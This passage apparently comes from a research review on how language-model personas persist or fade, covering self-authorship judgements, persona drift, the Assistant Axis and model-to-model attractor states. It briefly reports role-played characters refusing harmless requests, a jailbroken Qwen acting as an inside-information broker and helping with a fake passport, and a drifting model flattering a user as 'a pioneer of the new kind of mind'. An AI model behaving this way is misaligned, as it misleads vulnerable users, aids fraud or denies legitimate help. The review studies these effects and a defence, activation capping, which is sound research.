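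G. and Lindsey see a shift from simulating a character to "enaction", in which the model treats the assistant's words as its own actions. A simpler explanation is that a model predicts text more confidently when the author is familiar. Their results on personas fit this explanation, since post-training has made the default assistant the most familiar character. Low entropy alone also can't show that a model has a drive to keep its persona consistent. When a model is writing, its own probabilities determine the next word, so it can't be overconfident about that word.

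### Plans and prefills

In the experiment that comes closest to disturbing a persona, G. and Lindsey gave Llama open-ended requests, such as thinking of a food and explaining why it is interesting. In 50 attempts at each request, the chat model returned to the same few topics, while the base model's choices varied much more. The researchers then started the reply with a prefill, a few words about a different topic such as haggis. The chat model was less certain throughout the rest of its reply than when the user had asked about haggis. The base model became more certain, presumably because the prefill had narrowed down what to write about.

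So the chat model has something like a plan, and departing from it has a lasting effect. If the model had a drive to stay consistent, it would tend to return to its planned topic, but greater uncertainty doesn't show whether it did.

Llama could also report whether someone else had started its reply. To test this, G. and Lindsey let it answer the open-ended request freely, then replaced its stored activity for that request with the activity for the request about haggis before it gave its verdict. In all eight subjects they tried, this could make Llama deny writing an opening it had written. When they instead prefilled a reply and swapped in the activity for a matching request, Llama stopped reporting the prefill in four of five subjects and mostly stopped in the fifth.

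Llama therefore has no special access to who wrote a reply. It judges who wrote it by comparing the reply with what the request would have led it to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models compare text with their earlier intentions. In Llama, this comparison didn't use the representation of surprise that affects entropy, so a model's certainty and its judgement about who wrote something can vary independently.

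Earlier studies of self-recognition disagreed, perhaps for this reason. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* recounts, Panickssery and colleagues found that models could recognise their own text to some degree, and that better recognition went along with a preference for their own answers. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability, because models picked whichever answer seemed best. Wataoka and colleagues, whose work G. and Lindsey discuss, traced much of the preference to how predictable the text was. Models acting as judges favoured text that was more predictable to them, whoever had written it. Such a model would favour its own answers because it finds them predictable, even if it didn't recognise them or prefer them for being its own.

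### Authorship claims

In a follow-up, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked which texts a persona would claim as its own. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. The same model then read the summaries as each of those characters and as the default assistant, and judged whether it had written them.

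The characters gave an average probability of 0.78 to having written their own summaries, but they also claimed a good deal of text by others. The assistant gave a probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries, about the same as for its own, and only 0.05 for the pirate's. The pirate gave 0.97 to having written the dragon's summaries, while the dragon gave only 0.30 to having written the pirate's. "Me" must have referred to the voice the text was in rather than to the network, since one network had written everything.

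For the assistant, the claims were easy to predict. The more a character's summaries raised the assistant's entropy above that character's own, the less likely the assistant was to claim them, with a correlation of −0.81. One might expect the pirate to judge in the same way, by comparing its own certainty about a summary with the certainty of whoever wrote it. For distinctive characters like the pirate, this comparison failed. A different one worked better:

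entropy of the assistant on the text − entropy of the evaluating character on the text

The larger this difference, the more likely the character was to claim the text. The formula doesn't include who wrote it. Neither the dragon nor the pirate sounds like an assistant, so the pirate may be more certain than the assistant about the dragon's next word. If so, the pirate will tend to claim the dragon's summary.

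G. tried each of the 22 characters in place of the assistant in this formula. For seven of the eight most distinctive evaluators, the assistant ranked in the top three of the 23 candidates. For evaluators that resembled the assistant, the assistant ranked between 15th and 22nd. The assistant itself seems to have no such reference point. The base model also did poorly in this role for these evaluators.

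G. suggests that the model may be applying Bayes' rule to estimate whether the current character or the assistant wrote the text. The assistant would be the default alternative because post-training has made it the starting point from which prompts produce other characters. G. calls this speculative. Entropy is only a rough substitute for the likelihoods that Bayes' rule requires. When G. used these measures to predict the claims of an evaluator left out of the analysis, the predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual claims.

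Another experiment in the same paper shows something like the updating this account requires. Llama answered a question as a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant, and then read the answer under a prompt describing Llama as a helpful assistant. At first the text was two to three times as surprising as under the prompt for the persona that wrote it, but this gap shrank over the next several dozen tokens. This could happen if Llama gradually inferred that the speaker was, for example, a detective rather than an assistant, but also if it only picked up the detective's vocabulary.

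A model can make all these authorship claims just by drawing inferences about the speaker. Whether claiming a text gives it extra influence is a separate question. To test this, an experimenter could show the pirate two unlabelled opinions, one that it would claim and one that it would disown, and measure which had more effect on its next answer. The comparison would be fair only if both opinions were equally good evidence of what a pirate thinks. That would be hard to arrange, because the pirate would mostly claim the one that sounded like a pirate.

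## Why personas fade in long conversations

Assigned characters fade in most of the long conversations that researchers have measured. Researchers call this persona drift, and it is the most direct evidence against a strong drive to keep a persona consistent, because self-conditioning should strengthen a character with every reply in its voice.

### From eight rounds to a hundred

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chat model talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. For example, one copy might be told to reply in French and the other with lots of joy. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the answer followed the system prompt.

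Over 200 conversations with another copy of itself, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt significantly less within eight rounds. It also gradually began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages. Many of these prompts concerned format or language rather than character, so the results are better evidence about instructions than about personas.

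In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven chat models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds of conversation. The characters included the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and the boastful Gaston. In one kind of conversation, an interviewer asked the character about itself. In the other, the user's messages were real requests people had sent to chatbots, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The character's description stayed in the system prompt throughout, and every conversation fitted in the model's context window.

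Another model rated the characters' style, knowledge and consistency, and all three ratings fell, more so in the task conversations. Answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no character assigned. Gaston's replies contained fewer words like "Magnificent" and more phrases typical of the plain model. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished the characters from the plain model had fallen by 41 per cent. Personas also faded in larger models, but less.

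The characters also came to refuse more harmful requests, as the plain model did. But in the interviews they came to refuse more harmless requests too, which was not a move towards the default, because they had refused more of these than the plain model from the start.

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found a similar pattern in speaking styles. Over 100 turns, sarcastic personas softened and cold ones grew warmer. Both moved closer to each model's usual style, so the changes weren't just random.

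### What could make a character fade

Suppose the initial log odds favor the assistant over Gaston by 6 bits, and the system prompt shifts them 10 bits toward Gaston. Gaston then leads by 4 bits. The assistant's initial advantage explains why a fading Gaston would revert to the assistant, but it is constant, so it can't explain why Gaston's lead shrinks. For the lead to shrink, either the system prompt must lose some of its 10 bits or something in the conversation must favor the assistant.

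| Explanation | When the character should fade most | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant persona has a strong prior | When the character is unlike the assistant and the evidence for it weakens | Stronger evidence for the character |
| The model pays less attention to the system prompt | In any long conversation, whatever its subject | Repeating the prompt |
| The other speaker's messages are evidence too | When they read like messages to an assistant | Messages that suit the character |
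| Lapses into the default voice become evidence for it | After a few lapses | Rewriting the lapsed replies |
| Post-training rewards agreeing with the user | When the character is rude or contrary | A user who wants rudeness |

*Tracing the Persona Circuit*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, examined what happens inside models as they play roles. It describes how a model gathers clues about the character, combines them into a stable intention and then turns that intention into words. Characters often drifted when the requested trait was present inside the model but too weak to overcome the model's usual assistant behaviour. Strengthening the trait's signal, which required no retraining, made characters more consistent in long conversations.

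This fits the idea that the model still remembers the persona but has a strong prior that outweighs it. But a trait could be too weak either because its own signal has faded or because the influences opposing it have grown stronger.

### Does the system prompt lose influence?

Li and colleagues measured how much of a smaller Llama model's attention went to its system prompt. In the attention head they examined, the prompt's share stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Length alone doesn't explain that pattern. If attention were spread evenly, a 100-token prompt's share would fall gradually, from 10 per cent after 1,000 tokens to 5 per cent after 2,000. The other speaker's text may therefore matter.

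They acknowledge that this shows only that attention to the system prompt and how well models follow it decline together. Their remedy, split-softmax, increases attention to the prompt, and it made models follow the prompt better. However, extra attention to the prompt would probably reduce the drift whatever its cause.

If personas fade because the prompt gets further away, repeating the prompt should help. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations in which a model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The study used four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. After every four turns, all four models rated the symptoms visible in those turns on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without any reminder, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns.

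| Reminder | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences pointing back to the persona | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| The full description again | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| Specific advice on which symptoms to show | 18.9 | 87% |

The ranges cover reminders given on a fixed schedule and reminders given only after the ratings had changed noticeably. The second kind worked no better overall, perhaps because the ratings changed so often that this condition did little to limit when reminders were given.

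Repeating the full description helped, but it should have helped more if distance had been the only problem. The specific advice worked much better, though the comparison was biased in its favor, because the model that wrote the advice had access to the ratings for each symptom and Leins and colleagues judged the result on the same scale.

Each reminder was visible for only one reply. With the fixed schedule, scores held roughly steady across intervals with a reminder and fell by about 5 points across intervals without one. The 5-point drop includes the steep early decline, which makes the contrast look larger. Even so, the replies written with a reminder stayed in the context and did little to sustain the persona. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's earlier replies strongly influence its later ones.

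Some of the decline may also occur because the model is accurately predicting how a real conversation would change. A student who has already described losing her homework and daydreaming through maths may be talking about her weekend plans by the twentieth turn. Without ratings of real students' conversations, we can't tell how far the score should have fallen.

### An agent called Paul

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) examines what happens when the persona description disappears. Paul was a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 that chatted with its user on Discord. After a series of automated check-ins, the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else and denied that it could message the user.

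The failure came from a software fault that dropped Paul's description after the first turn while keeping the conversation. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repetitive check-ins displaced the persona, but none of 46 attempts reproduced the failure when the description was in the system prompt on every turn.

In a controlled comparison, the agent failed in none of 20 conversations with the description and in 37 of 40 without it. Failures included ignoring the user's message and disowning Paul. They were no more common after 15 check-ins than after one, but they could not have been, because one check-in was enough to cause a failure in all ten conversations. If the agent's replies to the check-ins had gradually strengthened the wrong persona, the failures would probably have differed between one check-in and 15.

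The conversation could sometimes maintain the Paul persona. When a chat full of personal detail replaced the check-ins, the agent never visibly disowned Paul in 20 conversations without the description. But normal replies didn't always mean the agent would still identify as Paul. In another version, the user didn't call the agent by name, and it replied without any sign of trouble. When the user then asked who was speaking, it identified itself as Claude all ten times.

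So a record of having been Paul was often not enough to make the agent continue as Paul. This is strong evidence that the system prompt matters. It is weaker evidence about the model's default, because the agent still had the system prompt for Claude Code, a coding tool, and may have been following that rather than falling back on its training.

### The other speaker's influence

Distance from the prompt alone can't easily explain the difference between interviews and tasks, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues still found it after adjusting for the number of tokens. People usually send recipe requests to an assistant, so a good predictor should treat such a request as slight evidence that an assistant will answer. Yet the characters also faded in the interviews, where every question was addressed to them.

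In conversations between models, one may adopt the other's role. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) describes a simulated client who asks for help with her finances and soon asks her adviser, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" The paper calls this echoing. It might be ordinary inference from the adviser's messages, or the model might simply be confusing the two speakers.

To reduce such mix-ups, they relabelled the history before each reply so that each model's own lines were marked as its own and the rest as its partner's. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, human annotators found echoing in 82 per cent of conversations before relabelling and in none afterwards. In the other pairings, echoing also fell to zero, from rates between 9 and 63 per cent. Much of the apparent drift in simulated conversations may therefore come from confusing labels. Relabelling had a smaller effect on the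 client's answers to questions about her values, feelings and motives, so it didn't remove every kind of drift.

### Lapses and agreement

Luo and Laban also suggest a feedback loop, in which one slip out of persona makes further slips more likely. A perfect predictor's own replies wouldn't, on average, raise or lower the probability it assigns to the persona, so this loop can cause steady fading only if something biases what the model writes.

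The sampling method could introduce that bias. Suppose Gaston boasts in 40 per cent of his replies and the assistant in 5 per cent. Each boast then raises the log odds of Gaston over the assistant by 3 bits, and each plain reply lowers them by about 0.66. If the model writes as Gaston would, the log odds rise by an average of 0.8 bits per reply. But if the program always picks the more probable kind of reply, Gaston never boasts, and the log odds fall by 0.66 bits each time. If Gaston boasted in 60 per cent of his replies, the same rule would make him boast in all of them.

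Luz de Araujo and colleagues used greedy decoding, which could have contributed to their results. But Li and colleagues still found drift when they sampled at a temperature of 1 and excluded only the least probable tokens.

Post-training may also make a character more agreeable than the prompt specifies, because human raters tend to reward agreement with the user. This could explain why sarcastic and cold personas soften, but a strong prior towards the default assistant would explain it equally well, because that assistant is also warm and polite. Testing a persona that flatters more than the default assistant does would help distinguish the two explanations. The flattery should persist if the cause is pressure to please, but decrease if the cause is a pull towards the default.

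### When the assistant drifts

"Drift" also describes an assistant that shifts into a different persona. To study this, Lu and colleagues had three open models answer questions as 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity. They subtracted the average activity across the characters from the default assistant's activity and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

The default assistant is almost at one end of the main direction along which the characters differ. Consultants and reviewers are nearby, and ghosts and bards are at the far end. Almost any change of character along this direction will therefore look like movement away from the assistant.

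The axis seems to start forming during pretraining. When researchers pushed two base models towards its assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people.

In conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, the models stayed close to the assistant persona when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B hedged at first about its own awareness and ended by telling a user whose family was worried, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

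The content of the latest user message predicted the model's position on the axis well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but predicted the change from its previous position poorly (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. That would be evidence that the persona has little inertia. But successive messages in a conversation are usually similar, so the latest message could predict the position well even if the model's earlier replies also affected it. To separate the two effects, the analysis would have to include the previous position as a predictor.

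The researchers could keep the models near the assistant by limiting their internal activity. If h is the activity at one layer, v the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ the lowest position allowed, then activation capping replaces h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, a position of 3 becomes 5 and a position of 8 does not change. Applying this at several layers cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without reducing overall scores on ability tests.

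Models can drift from the assistant persona even in coding sessions. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 57 real sessions between people and coding agents and asked unrelated questions at various points in a copy of each session. A model that normally says it has no preferences might name Python as its favourite language. With one long session as context, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 3-point scale of assistant-like manner than they did with meaningless filler of the same length.

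Most of this shift was present at the first measurement and didn't grow. Shuffled or unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so it doesn't look like a new character developing gradually. Inserting a short exchange reversed the shift in nearly all the models, but that exchange stated outright that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which is close to supplying the answer being tested for.

### Attractor states

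When two copies of a model talk to each other, the conversation may drift far from where it began. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. This "spiritual bliss" state appeared in more than 90 per cent of such conversations. One proposed explanation is that each copy responds with slightly more enthusiasm than the other showed.

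Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or another model. They converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. Debates between copies started out similar across models, but ended in a different region of the space defined by these numbers for each model. The regions were much the same when the copies had no side to defend, and when the researchers repeated some of the debates.

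When different models debated, they influenced each other. Let s_A and s_B be where models A and B end up when each debates itself, and m where A ends up when it debates B. The pull on A is

(m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

which is 0 if A ends where it would have ended with its own copy, and 1 if it moves the full distance towards B's usual endpoint. The average pull was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself.

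Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like", which fairly describes where the conversations end. But a basin of attraction would also require a model to return after being pushed away. The closest thing to a push was pairing the models with a different partner, and they mostly settled partway towards that partner instead of returning. Self-conditioning could also produce such regions, because two copies with the same habits keep giving each other evidence for the same style.

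Each model's stated position settled at its own level, rather than simply hardening, when the models weren't assigned sides. When they were, several softened their positions, while Grok 4.1 kept its position.

### Where the measures disagree

The two studies of coding reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. Lu and colleagues looked at models' internal activity while they helped with code, and Ding and colleagues asked models personal questions after much longer sessions. A model could remain a helpful programmer and still become more willing to name a favourite language.

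Asking a model who it is can also fail to show that its persona has faded. In Ding and colleagues' sessions, the models' manner changed, but their answers about their identity hardly did. Leins and colleagues cite earlier studies in which simulated people described their persona consistently when asked, even as it faded from their spontaneous behaviour.

Luo and Laban measure drift as the distance between a character's first answer to a question and its later ones. This catches changes that a yes-or-no check would miss, but it also counts justified changes as drift, such as a worried client feeling better after good advice.

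Results also depend on the judge. Across all 57 coding sessions, Ding and colleagues' main judge measured an average drift of 0.165 points for one recent model. Judges from five model families gave conflicting results even on whether the average change was towards or away from the assistant, but consistent results on which models drifted more. The fading of fictional characters is better established, because ratings, questionnaires and word counts all show it.

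### A strong prior or a drive?

Priors and evidence can explain much of both kinds of drift. The system prompt is evidence for an assigned character, but the model's prior favours the assistant. Even so, a conversation can still supply evidence for a different character, such as a devoted confidant. If this is right, the practical requests that keep the model acting as the assistant should also weaken other characters.

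Requests for explanations or help with tasks seem to move a model back toward its assistant persona. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a jailbreak had turned Qwen into a broker of inside information. Questions about the broker's background moved it further from the assistant persona, while requests for explanations brought it back. After enough such requests, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts. Personas also fade faster in task conversations, which fits this pattern.

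After a hundred answers in Gaston's voice, a good predictor should be almost certain that the next one will be in his voice too. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, later examples count for less than earlier ones, but they never count against the persona. Gaston's persona still faded in the interviews, so the models must have lost some of the evidence or been biased against it.

A strong prior toward the assistant, which regains influence as the model loses track of other evidence, explains the models' behavior better than a drive to be the assistant does. One could see the return to the default as such a drive, since it goes beyond what the visible context warrants. But the drive should be strongest against a character that has only a short description to support it, and that is when the models played their characters best. It should also have kept the models in the assistant persona during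 the emotional conversations, where no prompt asked for another one.

The results for the simulated students are harder to interpret. Their symptoms faded again whenever a reminder disappeared, which could be because something pulls the model towards the assistant persona on every turn, or because the model gives recent text more weight than old text.
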